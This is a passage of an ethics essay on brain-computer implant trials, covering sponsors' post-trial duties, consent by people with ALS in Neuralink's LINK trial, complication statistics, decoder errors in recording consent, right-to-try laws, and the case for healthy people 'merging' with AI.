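American courts have generally decided that sponsors don't owe participants continued treatment after a trial ends. Foulkes and colleagues trace this to cases about drugs. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), patients with Parkinson's disease asked a federal appeals court to make Amgen keep supplying an experimental treatment after it had ended the trial. The court refused. It found that Amgen was not a party to the consent agreement the patients had signed, and that the researchers had no authority to make promises on Amgen's behalf. It also found that Amgen had no duty to act primarily for the patients' benefit.

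A participant deciding whether to accept an implant may trust a doctor who tells her that the team will look after her, although the company that makes the parts has promised nothing. If she doesn't realise this, she has misunderstood one of the main risks.

*Abney* is a weaker precedent for an implant that clearly works, because the court also relied on doubts about whether the Parkinson's treatment was safe and effective, including evidence of brain damage in monkeys. Foulkes and colleagues think courts might decide differently about brain implants, because participants depend on them and cannot simply stop using them. Fins, Merner and colleagues go further in *Identity Theft, Deep Brain Stimulation, and the Primacy of Post-trial Obligations* (2024), arguing that failing to provide access after a trial breaches disability law.

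Ethical guidance goes further than the courts have, but it is vague about funding. A working group that advises the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded that the professional parties to a trial have a "limited, shared responsibility" to help participants keep devices that benefit them, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices*. The group then brought former participants, researchers, insurers and regulators together in May 2022 to discuss what this should mean in practice. Some NIH grants now require a plan for long-term care.

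The company, the hospital and the funder all gain from the research, so it is fair for them to share the responsibility, but each can wait for the others to act. Foulkes and colleagues find that most of those involved agree that participants need care, yet nobody has taken charge of providing it. They cite an international survey in which 88% of researchers had included post-trial plans in their ethics board submissions and 77% in their consent agreements. But a plan may be only a notice that support will end. Consent forms often tell participants to ask their insurer to cover the device, and to pay for it themselves if the insurer refuses.

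In *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026) tried to reach agreement in Australia by convening 24 experts, who produced 11 recommendations on matters such as what to tell participants and how to plan for a trial that ends early. At least 88% of voters supported each recommendation, but only 14 people voted, and the panel included no current or former user of a neural implant. The panel called for a framework to settle who is responsible and suggested a central fund for maintenance and repairs that the public health system doesn't cover, but it did not say which party should pay.

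The best argument for making researchers and sponsors responsible is that they helped create the participant's dependence. NeuroVista had no duty to supply a warning system to everyone with epilepsy, but it gave one to Leggett, learned from her brain for three years and left her with a loss she would not otherwise have had. She also took the risks of a first-in-human trial that may benefit later patients and companies.

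### The sponsors' case

Sponsors can reply that an unlimited duty would stop many trials from starting. Without the NeuroVista trial, for example, Leggett would have had no warning light. Most trials don't lead to a new treatment, and a company can't easily keep a factory line and a team of engineers going for a handful of people. The *Abney* court gave weight to this concern when it declined to discourage sponsors from running trials. Higgins and colleagues also warn against placing an "insurmountable burden" on sponsors and researchers, and note that start-ups and academic teams may find the costs hardest to bear.

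This is a good objection to an unlimited duty but a weaker one to a duty with a fixed term and budget. Suppose it had cost $500,000 a year in total to support the three people for whom NeuroVista's system worked best. Ten years of support would have cost $5 million, or about 7% of the $70 million the company spent. The true cost might be several times higher, because replacement parts for an abandoned design are expensive. But a sponsor can estimate this cost before a trial begins, and a central fund could spread it over many trials.

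Foulkes and colleagues argue that abandoning participants could also hold back research, because people will stop volunteering. That may happen, but it would be unwise to rely on it to discipline companies, because people with severe alternatives may volunteer even on bad terms. Leggett, for example, agreed to her operation without hesitating. These are the people sponsors can most easily exploit, so someone else has to insist on better terms.

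### Can someone consent to a company's failure?

People can validly accept uncertain risks, including the risk that the company that makes their implant will become insolvent. Suppose a researcher tells a woman that the company has enough money for two years, that many such companies fail and that no one else can repair the device. If she understands this and still prefers two good years to none, the surgeon may operate. Refusing her only because the company might fail would be paternalistic.

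Her consent to an implant that the company may stop supporting doesn't cover an operation to remove it, so a surgeon will have to ask her again. Her consent also doesn't show that the terms are fair. If the company could easily have set aside money for her care and chose not to, it may be exploiting her even though she knew the risk and expected to benefit.

The patient must be told about the risk in terms she can use. "Support will continue for the life of the device" would mislead her if the company had 18 months of funding and no reserve. If it became insolvent, she would probably be one creditor among many, and a court could award her money but might not be able to get her a replacement battery. A promise of long-term care gives her good reason to accept the implant only if the money for it has already been set aside where the company's creditors cannot take it. Someone other than the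 company must also have the designs, the software and the right to use them.

Even with all this information, she may not be able to imagine how much losing the device would hurt. That doesn't invalidate her consent, any more than it does for other treatments whose effects people can't fully imagine. But it is a reason for the company to bear more of the risk, because the company can estimate its chances of failing much better than she can.

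## People with ALS and AI-driven brain implants

People with ALS have little time to find out whether a company will still be there to support their implant. The disease kills the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. People lose the ability to walk, use their hands, speak and swallow, in an order that varies. Most die within two to five years of their first symptoms, usually because their breathing muscles fail, though a ventilator can add years. Up to half also have some change in thinking or behaviour, and roughly one in ten develops dementia, so doctors need to check carefully whether each patient has the capacity to consent.

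As Silverman notes, Neuralink's device neither cures ALS nor restores natural speech. Someone who refuses it will probably die at about the same time as someone who accepts. They give up a better way to communicate and use a computer, though they may have other ways of doing both. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that before his operation, Casey Harrell managed 6.8 words a minute through people trained to interpret his speech, and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150. His alternative to an implant was near-silence, which is severe, but a recruiter who presents an implant as a dying person's last chance misdescribes the choice.

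### What Neuralink is offering

Neuralink's LINK trial, announced in November 2026, is the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. More than 30 people had already received the company's implant in smaller studies. The FDA's clearance doesn't allow Neuralink to sell the device. Faisal (2026), in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*, reports that enrolment is open to adults with severe paralysis from ALS, but that Neuralink has not named the hospitals or said how many participants it wants. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) adds that surgeons will operate under general anaesthesia and that follow-up will last 24 months, though the company's announcement gave no length for the trial.

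During the operation, a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, and the surgeon fixes the implant in the skull. Software then turns the signals for intended hand movements into cursor movements. Someone who can't speak could use the cursor to type. LINK isn't testing direct decoding of speech, for which Neuralink has a separate study.

Neuralink has not published LINK's full entry criteria, but they may resemble those of its earlier studies. Syfrah (2024) reproduces the registry entry for PRIME, the first American study. FindATrial's *Robotically implanted Neuralink N1 brain-computer interface to control external devices* covers the British version, and Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE* covers the speech study. UC Davis' *Connect-One* describes a speech study that a rival company, Paradromics, is running.

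| Study | Planned size | What a person with ALS needs to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME (Neuralink, US) | 15 | Severe paralysis of all four limbs for at least a year |
| GB-PRIME (Neuralink, UK) | 7 | Severe arm impairment and inability to walk, or weakness expected to reach that point within a year |
| VOICE (Neuralink, US) | 6 | Severe speech impairment and impaired arms |
| Connect-One (Paradromics, US) | 2 | Severe speech and arm impairment, a wheelchair, and another reliable way to communicate |

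Neuralink's three studies also require a life expectancy of at least 12 months. PRIME's criteria leave people with ALS little time to enrol, because they must have been severely paralysed for a year and still expect to live for another. The British criteria let people decide earlier, when they may still be able to talk the decision over.

All four studies require a caregiver, so a husband or daughter can effectively veto the patient's participation. An exhausted caregiver may also push for the operation in the hope that the device will lighten their work. Researchers should therefore speak to the patient alone at least once.

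The PRIME, GB-PRIME and Connect-One trials all exclude people who already have certain implanted devices, so a woman who accepts a cursor implant while she can still talk may be unable to join Connect-One after she loses her speech. She needs to know this before surgery, particularly if she most wants to keep her speech.

### The first recipient's threads

Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed in an accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Over the following weeks, most of the implant's electrode threads, about 85% according to press reports, pulled out of his brain tissue, and he lost much of his control over the cursor. Neuralink's engineers rewrote the software to make better use of the remaining electrodes, and his performance recovered. The company later said that it had changed the surgery for its second recipient and had seen no thread retraction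 in him.

Reuters reported in May 2024 that Neuralink had known from animal tests that the implant's threads might retract. If so, Arbaugh should have heard about it before the operation. The retraction does not seem to have injured him, but it threatened the only benefit he could get from the surgery. A consent discussion that covers bleeding and infection but not the implant's loss of function leaves out a large part of the risk.

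Outsiders can check little of this. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* reported that the company had sent a paper on its first three patients to the New England Journal of Medicine, and PYMNTS (2025) dates the news to October 2025. Three patients are a small fraction of the people who now have the implant. According to PRIME's registry entry, Neuralink will track adverse events for up to 72 months but won't share data on individual participants. The company could still give every LINK candidate a count of the serious adverse events and lost functions among all earlier recipients.

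### Other routes to an implant

Synchron threads its device, the Stentrode, through a vein to reach the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. The first two participants in its American COMMAND trial were men of 67 and 73 with advanced ALS, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*. Both depended on ventilators and could not speak, but they could use an eye tracker, so they could consent without relying on the implant. The Connect-One study's entry criteria also require participants to be able to consent without an implant. Michigan Medicine has implanted the device in that study's first participant.

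China is ahead in approving brain implants, but not for ALS. Chen, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*, report that an implant called NEO, which China approved in March 2026, had been tested in a trial with 32 participants at 11 hospitals. Its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain and don't enter the tissue. The approval covers hand movement in people with injuries high in the spinal cord. China's clinical trial registry also listed four trials of implants that penetrate the brain, two for spinal cord injury and two for epilepsy. People with ALS in China would have to look to smaller studies that hospitals run themselves.

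### How likely are complications?

The best safety record comes from BrainGate, the American research programme in which Harrell takes part. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) summarises its results for 14 people who had implants between 2004 and 2021. Over 12,203 days of follow-up, investigators recorded 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. Each person had about two events per year on average, and a serious one every five or six years. About half of the events involved irritated skin, mostly around the connector that passes through the scalp. Nobody had a deep infection from the device that required hospital treatment or removal. Two people had seizures soon after surgery.

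These figures count events, not people, so a candidate can't use them to work out her own chance of a complication. One participant with recurring skin trouble could account for many of the events. Neuralink's wireless implant should avoid the skin trouble because it has no connector through the scalp, but nobody could have learned from BrainGate's rigid electrodes that Neuralink's flexible threads might retract.

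Small numbers also make a clean record look safer than it is. If each recipient has a probability p of some complication, the chance of seeing none among n people is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. For the 14 BrainGate participants, it is about 19%. Synchron's earlier trial, SWITCH, found no blocked veins in four people after a year, which is compatible with a risk as high as 53%. A complication that none of 30 people had could still affect nearly one in ten. A company would need about 300 recipients with no cases to say with the same confidence that the risk was below 1%.

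The evidence is thinner than the number of published studies can suggest. Xing and colleagues cite one review that found 165 papers about only 67 people with implants, because many papers described the same participants. Another review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, counted 80 people across 112 studies, fewer than a fifth of which assessed clinical outcomes. If a doctor tells a patient that "over a hundred studies" support the technology, that figure counts some people several times.

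An honest disclosure would include how many people have this particular device, how long they have had it, what happened to each of them, and how large a risk could have gone unnoticed, because a single percentage would hide that uncertainty.

The consent conversation should cover the possibility that an implant can stop being usable for someone with ALS even if the hardware lasts and the company stays in business. A Dutch woman with ALS used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, though engineers found no fault in the device, and she stopped using it 7.5 years after surgery.

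### Why people take part

People with ALS will not accept just any surgery to get a brain-computer interface (BCI). Jane Huggins and colleagues surveyed 61 of them by telephone in 2011. To get a BCI, 84% would wear an electrode cap and 72% would have outpatient surgery, but only 41% would have an operation that required a short hospital stay, as implant trials then did. The answers were hypothetical and the devices of the time did much less than today's, so willingness may well be higher now.

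Those who do join often talk about purpose. *Recognizing Brain Pioneering as Hard Work* (Versalovic, Mamede and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people who had implants in studies that offered no treatment. Several, unprompted, compared taking part to a job. They trained for an hour or two at a time, up to three times a week, often for three to five years. A former health worker valued the chance to keep giving back, but spent six hours away from home for each session, and their pressure ulcers got worse.

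These interviews support the view that the participants agreed voluntarily. Someone who wants colleagues, useful work and a part in helping later patients would still have those reasons to take part after learning that the device won't help them personally, so therapeutic misconception is less of a worry. But the interviewers asked mainly what taking part was like, not why people had agreed, and people can find such reasons after the operation. LINK's participants will also have more hope of benefiting personally.

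Money is unlikely to be the main attraction. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* reports that participants in one Californian trial get $50 a session, up to $5,000 a year. Fame and flattery may have more influence. *Research participants as 'pioneers'?* reports that Neuralink's video of Arbaugh playing chess had 96.8 million views. On its *Clinical Trials* page, Neuralink invites readers to "pioneer the future of brain technology". Below that are happy quotations from its first three recipients, including Arbaugh, who says he found work through the implant. Publishing true success stories is fine, but a candidate who has seen only those has a poor sample, so the researcher taking consent should also tell her about the retracted threads.

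### Deciding before speech is gone

Someone with ALS who gets an implant early can ask questions in their own voice, recover from surgery while they are stronger, and learn to use the device before depending on it. They also take the risks of brain surgery sooner than they need to, perhaps for a device that a better one will soon replace. Waiting gives up these advantages, and someone who waits too long may become too ill for surgery.

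Someone who chooses an implant early has to predict how they will feel about life without speech, and healthy people tend to predict this badly. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed, said they were happy. Most had had strokes, not ALS, and unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. Even so, a newly diagnosed person who expects silence to be unbearable could be wrong, and might accept more surgical risk than they would later think worthwhile.

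In the anorexia cases, the treatment itself might change what a patient wants. With ALS, the disease will change a patient's circumstances, and perhaps her values, whether or not she has the implant, so refusing surgery would not keep her as she is. She can only decide using her present preferences, and consent based on them can be valid. Researchers can help her predict what she will want later by arranging for her to meet people with advanced ALS, some with implants and some who use eye trackers instead.

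Her early consent covers the operation and the first months of use. After that, the team should ask for her consent again at agreed times, particularly when her last means of communication besides the implant is about to fail. Before then, she should write an advance directive in case she later loses all ability to communicate.

The implant may also affect a more serious decision, whether to accept a permanent ventilator. She might accept one because she expects to keep talking to her family through the implant. If the implant later fails, she could be alive, fully aware and unable to tell anyone that she wants the ventilator turned off. Doctors should discuss the two treatments together and ask whether she would still want the ventilator without the implant.

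### When consent passes through the decoder

A speech decoder like Harrell's works in two stages. A neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model then looks for a sentence that fits both those estimates and ordinary English. In simplified form, the choice between two sentences A and B, given the brain signals S, depends on:

P(A | S) ÷ P(B | S) = [P(S | A) ÷ P(S | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

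The first bracket measures how well each sentence matches the signals. The second measures how common the language model takes each sentence to be.

Suppose a woman tries to say "I don't want to continue", and her brain signals favour that over "I want to continue" by three to one. If the language model treats the second sentence as five times as common, the odds become three to five and the screen shows her agreeing to continue. These numbers are invented. But the two sentences differ only by the short word "don't", and the model's estimate of which sentence is more common may outweigh a weak signal for that word.

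Good decoders make few such mistakes. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that Harrell's decoder got 97.5% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000. If errors were independent, a 12-word sentence would still have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. An error hardly matters in casual conversation, where he can correct it or let it go, but it matters a great deal if the sentence is the only record that he agreed to another operation.

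Some software proposes whole replies. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first recipient with ALS, sometimes picked from answers drafted by the chatbot Grok. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He happily adopted the joke as his own, and people without implants use suggested replies too. But choosing the best of three options is weak evidence of consent if none of them matched what he would have said himself.

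The safest solution is to take consent through something other than the implant. Harrell kept his eye movements and some movement in his neck, and an eye tracker or an agreed blink is enough for yes and no. If the implant is the only channel left, researchers could verify a withdrawal like this:

1. Turn off sentence completion, suggested replies and any language model that can alter the answer.
2. Use two very different signals for yes and no, such as attempting to move a hand and resting, and test them on questions whose answers the team already knows.
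3. Ask about the decision in both directions, so that "yes" means stopping in half of the questions and continuing in the other half.
4. Repeat the questions on another day, with someone present who works for neither the company nor the research team.
5. Keep the raw signals, so that an outside expert can check what the software did with them.

Asking both whether the person wants to stop and whether they want to continue exposes a decoder that drifts towards "yes". Repeating the questions guards against chance, because a decoder giving random answers would indicate stopping in at least nine out of ten questions only about 1% of the time.

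If a participant appears to say that she wants to stop, researchers should suspend the research sessions at once and verify afterwards, because a mistaken pause does little harm. If she appears to agree to new surgery, they should verify that before operating. While the research is paused, she must still be able to use the implant to communicate. If she asks the team to turn off the implant itself, they should agree with her on a time to turn it back on and ask whether she still wants it off.

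Independent checks are needed because people who badly want to hear from a patient can see answers that aren't there. In 2019 the journal PLOS Biology retracted a paper that reported yes-and-no communication with four people with ALS who could no longer move even their eyes. Another scientist had reanalysed the data and could not find the effect. Relatives had good reason to believe those answers and might have relied on them to decide about treatment.

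### Would a right to try help?

Many people with ALS will never qualify for a trial. They may live too far from a hospital that runs one, need regular MRI scans or have too little time left. Right-to-try laws aim to let such patients get experimental treatments outside trials. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 is named after four patients, three of whom had ALS.

The Act applies to people with a life-threatening illness who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. Their doctor must certify this, and they must consent in writing. The treatment must have completed a phase 1 trial, the earliest kind in humans, and still be in development. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to approve its use. The manufacturer doesn't have to supply it, but the law limits the manufacturer's liability if it does. The Act covers only drugs and biological products, so nobody can use it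 to get a Neuralink implant.

Few patients have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's public summaries for the early years list only a small number of products. The FDA receives more than a thousand drug requests a year through expanded access, its older route to unapproved treatments, and approves about 99% of them. Matthew Bellina, one of the men named in the Act, used it to receive NurOwn, a stem-cell therapy for ALS. In 2020 NurOwn failed to meet the main goal of a large trial, and in 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 1 that the evidence did not show it worked.

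States have gone further. About 40 had their own laws by the time Congress acted, and many of those laws mention devices. Since 2022, several states have added treatments tailored to one patient's genes. Montana extended access in 2023 to people who aren't terminally ill, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that sell experimental treatments. But a state can't waive federal rules on unapproved devices, so these laws alone would not give patients access to an implant.

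Supporters make a serious argument that a dying adult should be free to take a risk that a regulator would not. They add that paperwork uses up time the patient doesn't have, and that a high approval rate doesn't account for the doctors who never apply. Opponents reply that refusals usually come from companies, not the FDA, because the companies have little of the drug or fear that a bad outcome will harm its prospects. The FDA has also said that it improved about one request in ten, for example by changing the dose or the consent form.

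Opponents have the better case, even for someone who cares mainly about patients' freedom. The Act removes review but doesn't require manufacturers to provide treatment, so it does little about the most common obstacle, which is the manufacturer's refusal. It also removes the people best placed to notice that a patient has misunderstood. That loss would be worse for an implant than for a drug, because the recipient needs surgery, months of training, and engineers for as long as the device works. A company could comply with a right-to-try law by implanting a device without promising any support afterwards.

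The FDA already allows compassionate use of experimental devices for patients who have a serious condition and no good alternative. It normally expects an independent doctor's assessment, agreement from the chair of an ethics board and the patient's informed consent. A fast decision through that route would be more useful than a right to try for someone with ALS who narrowly misses LINK's criteria. Neuralink would still have to agree to provide the implant and pay for its upkeep.

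## Healthy people offered implants to keep up with AI

People with ALS want an implant to recover abilities they have lost to the disease. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, think healthy people will also need a closer connection to computers, because they may otherwise fall behind AI. An implant for that purpose would be an enhancement. Some of the people building the AI that would create this severe alternative also hope to sell the implant.

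### The case for merging

Musk claims that AI will become much more intelligent than people. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he points out that humans have pushed gorillas and chimpanzees into small corners of the world, and says that we must merge with machines to avoid a similar fate. He also wants merging to bring about a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations don't have a monopoly on it. In 2019 he put the idea more mildly, saying that people would "have the option of merging with AI", according to Research & Development World. How freely anyone could refuse to merge depends greatly on whether it is an option or a necessity.

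In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans may be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a simple program that starts up a more powerful one). Merging in his sense does not have to involve surgery. He thinks it has already begun with phones and social media, and that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot.

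Hudson (2017) replied that this assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. This is a real gap, because the harm conflict would do to humans doesn't give a more capable AI any reason to merge with them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues instead that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion of human and machine. This version doesn't rely on the machines' goodwill, but it supports any tool that helps people understand AI, including tools that aren't implanted.

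Altman also wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", but ended by calling for worldwide coordination. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who want to go beyond human limits almost always present this as fate. Someone who believes them will think she can only accept an implant or be left behind. She may overlook the option of supporting rules that slow the technology down or share its benefits.

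### What exists in 2026

Altman is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, a company that wants to build brain-computer interfaces for as many people as possible. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company has raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Altman takes part in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI will work with the company on AI models for its research.

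Merge Labs plans to detect brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than Neuralink's electrodes. Ultrasound alone gives a weaker signal than an electrode next to a neuron, so the company wants to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect. It hasn't said how it would deliver the proteins, but Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach* (2025) reported that the company was considering gene therapy to modify brain cells, together with an ultrasound device implanted in the head. The first version of the device might rest on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might sit outside the body.

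Merge Labs describes its approach as less invasive, and it would involve less cutting, but it might be harder to reverse. Nobody could remove the altered genes from millions of neurons, so they would remain even after a surgeon took out an ultrasound implant or the person took off an external device. Whether this caused any harm would depend on what the proteins made from those genes did over several decades, which no short trial could show.

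Core Memory reports that most of the technology doesn't exist yet in a form that could go into a medical device, and that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Merge Labs intends to start with medical trials, and one of its founders expects the work to take many years.

Neuralink is further ahead, but its work so far has been with patients. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes its two main products, one for paralysis and one for blindness. *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reports Musk's promise of eventual "superhuman cybernetic abilities." Neuralink's president hopes to put an implant in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, but the company's American approvals cover only experimental use in patients, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon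 Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*.

Nobody has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's cognition, and no company is known to have offered one to a healthy customer. The closest studies were of people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures, and the results are weak evidence about healthy brains. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus, using patterns based on each patient's own brain activity, improved memory scores by about 35%. In 2016, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had found that a simpler kind of stimulation made similar patients' memory worse.

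In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who was healthy, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his brain to get recordings for his research on speech. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later had to remove the electronics. He understood the procedure as well as anyone could, and it offered no improvement in his abilities.

In a 2024 interview (Fridman, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said that Neuralink could consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of people have used the device for years at minimal risk. That is a sensible condition, and by late 2026 the device had only a few dozen recipients. But Musk also wants to give paralysed patients faster communication than healthy people have, because "While we're in there, why not?" A patient who agrees to an implant so that she can use a computer hasn't agreed to extra functions. If they add any risk,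 she should be able to refuse them and still get the treatment.

### Would refusing cost people their jobs?

The proposal is about a future in which refusing an implant would leave people much worse off. Sterri's *AI and the Transition Paradox* describes one version, in which AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, employers want little human labour, and most people lose their main income and whatever meaning and status they get from work. Altman expects something similar. The Nation (2026) quotes him saying that "entire classes of jobs will go away", and Fortune (2026) reports his worry that the balance of power between labour and capital will change if it becomes hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. Fortune also notes that some current job losses blamed on AI may have other causes.

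Losing one's livelihood is a severe alternative by ordinary standards. But Sterri also expects AI to create enormous wealth. If governments shared that wealth widely, someone who refused an implant might lose her career and still live comfortably. The harm of refusing will therefore depend on political decisions as well as on the technology.

It is also doubtful that an implant would save her job. Suppose she processes insurance claims for $40 each, an implant would let her work twice as fast and charge $20, and AI can do equally good work alone. The implant protects her from the AI only if

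cost with an implant < cost of AI alone < cost without an implant

The implant helps her keep her job only while the AI costs between $20 and $40 a claim. Above that range she can compete without it, and below it she loses her job either way. AI prices tend to fall, so she might live with the implant for the rest of her life after it had protected her job for only a few years. Employers may keep people for other reasons, such as wanting a human to be accountable for decisions, but she doesn't need an implant to be accountable.

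An early implant may also go out of date quickly. Vance, in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story that shares its title with Altman's essay, points out that Noland Arbaugh's implant was by definition the worst that Neuralink would ever make. It was still worth having for Arbaugh, who could otherwise only work a computer with a stick in his mouth. A healthy person can wait for a better implant, or for a device she can take off. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, expects people to direct AI through a band around the head within a couple of years, though she works for the company developing it and calls her predictions optimistic. If such a band did most of what an implant could do, a healthy person would lose very little by refusing surgery.

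### Would a faster connection close the gap?

Musk's main argument for implants is that people communicate far more slowly than AI could. He estimates that people average less than one bit per second over a day, since they don't produce 86,400 words or symbols in its 86,400 seconds. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second, he says, waiting for a human to say something would be "like talking to a tree". He hoped in 2024 that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years.

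By his own figures, an AI would still communicate a million times faster than a person with the implant he hopes for, because a terabit is a million megabits. That is down from more than a trillion times faster without the implant, but the person would still seem extremely slow.

People may be limited by how fast they think rather than by the speed of the connection. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people think and act at about ten bits per second, in tasks as different as typing and memorising cards. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate, so a telephone would serve him just as well. If they are right, a megabit connection would be idle nearly all the time.

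A device might pick up thoughts that a person never puts into words. Bashkansky imagines being confused by a chart's labels and having software work out what she would probably say, then send that instruction to an AI. This could well be useful, but the software would supply much of the message, as a language model does when it completes a paralysed person's sentence. The extra speed would therefore come partly from leaving decisions to the machine. Current implants also record from too little of the brain to do this. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the coverage of 1,000 electrodes at no more than 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to control a cursor. Aleph is developing a rival technology, but Merge Labs' founders make the same criticism.

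Musk's better reply is that people don't need to match AI to direct it. He thinks humans could be a "source of will" for AI, much as the older limbic system is for the cortex, the thinking part of the brain. In his account, the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system but works mostly to satisfy it. This comparison shows that a less intelligent system can sometimes direct a more intelligent one, but it weakens the case for surgery. If an AI is disposed to do what people want, they can tell it by speaking or typing, and if it isn't, a faster connection gives it no reason to start. An implant might make people's wishes easier to convey, but a healthy person would have to weigh that modest benefit against the risk of a stroke.

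### When everyone accepts

Even if implants did nothing to help people compete with AI, they might help people compete with each other. Suppose everyone in a profession earns 100, and that an implant makes its user more attractive to clients without increasing the total amount of work. If a share s of the workers have implants, those workers earn 100 + 30(1 − s) and the others earn 100 − 30s. The implant costs its user 20 in risk and burden. After that cost, the two groups end up with:

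With an implant: 100 + 30(1 − s) − 20 = 110 − 30s

Without one: 100 − 30s

A worker is always 10 better off with the implant, however many others have it.

| Share of workers with implants | With an implant, after its cost | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 110 | 100 |
| Half | 95 | 85 |
| Almost all | 80 | 70 |

If all the workers accept, each ends up with 80 instead of the 100 they would have had if nobody had accepted. Average earnings before costs are 100 at every level of adoption, so the implants only move money between workers, and everyone has paid 20 for one. Once more than a third have accepted, even the workers with implants are worse off than they were at the start.

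Nobody in this example has threatened or misinformed anyone. The last worker to decide has seen her income fall from 100 to 70. She knows that the implant will raise it to 80, but she would rather live in a world without implants. Her consent is valid on Wertheimer's test because neither the surgeon nor her competitors will violate her rights if she refuses. Her competitors have taken some of her clients, but that is a normal part of business and doesn't wrong her. Feinberg might call the offer coercive if an income of 70 left her destitute, though he would usually still count her consent as valid.

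Zimmerman's theory is harder to apply. If one clinic sold all the other implants, it helped cause her loss and now makes money from it. But it isn't keeping her from her old position as the kidnapper kept his victim from the mainland. Her income fell because other people freely bought implants. The clinic may still exploit her. She will accept any implant that costs her less than 30 in total, so the clinic could raise its price by 9 and leave everyone with 71. Each worker would then gain 1 by accepting, but the workers together would have lost nearly a third of what they started with.

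So each consent is valid, and a surgeon may rely on it. But each worker who accepts gains 10 and costs the others 30 in total. She can't fix this by refusing, which would only make her poorer. A ban on the implants would help all the workers, and it wouldn't have to treat anyone as incapable of deciding. A worker could therefore sensibly accept an implant and still vote for the ban. In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem among ice hockey players, who went without helmets because the others did. One player said that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

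People can agree to stop most competitive habits later, but with implants they might agree too late. If most of the 20 is the risk of surgery, workers who have had the operation can't recover it by giving up their implants, and removing them would mean another operation. The best time to make a rule is when the first worker is deciding, but at that point the implant looks like a gain of 10 that doesn't obviously harm anyone.

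The example assumes that implants don't make the profession more productive. If they also made each user's work worth another 25, everyone would end up at 105, and a ban would do more harm than good. Reading gave people an advantage over those who couldn't read, but it also made whole societies richer. Nobody yet knows whether enhancing implants would do the same or only give users an advantage that disappears once everyone has one. A ban would also stop people who wanted an implant for reasons unrelated to work.

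If AI took another 50 from every worker, the last worker would have 20 without an implant and 30 with it. Her alternative would then be severe, but the implant would help her no more than before. She might feel much more pressure to accept an implant that did very little about her real problem.

There is some evidence that people feel pressure to keep up. In a 2008 online poll by the journal Nature about drugs that are supposed to improve concentration, a third of respondents said they would feel pressure to give such drugs to their children if other children at school were taking them. The respondents were self-selected, so the figure may not hold for parents in general. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until implants can augment their intelligence. An adult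 who gets an implant to keep up at least consents for herself, which a small child can't do.

### Companies that build AI and fund implants

The workers in the example made things worse for each other unintentionally. The situation is different when a company builds the AI that threatens people's jobs and also owns part of the company that sells the implant, as OpenAI does through its investment in Merge Labs. Musk is in a similar position because he controls both Neuralink and the AI company xAI.

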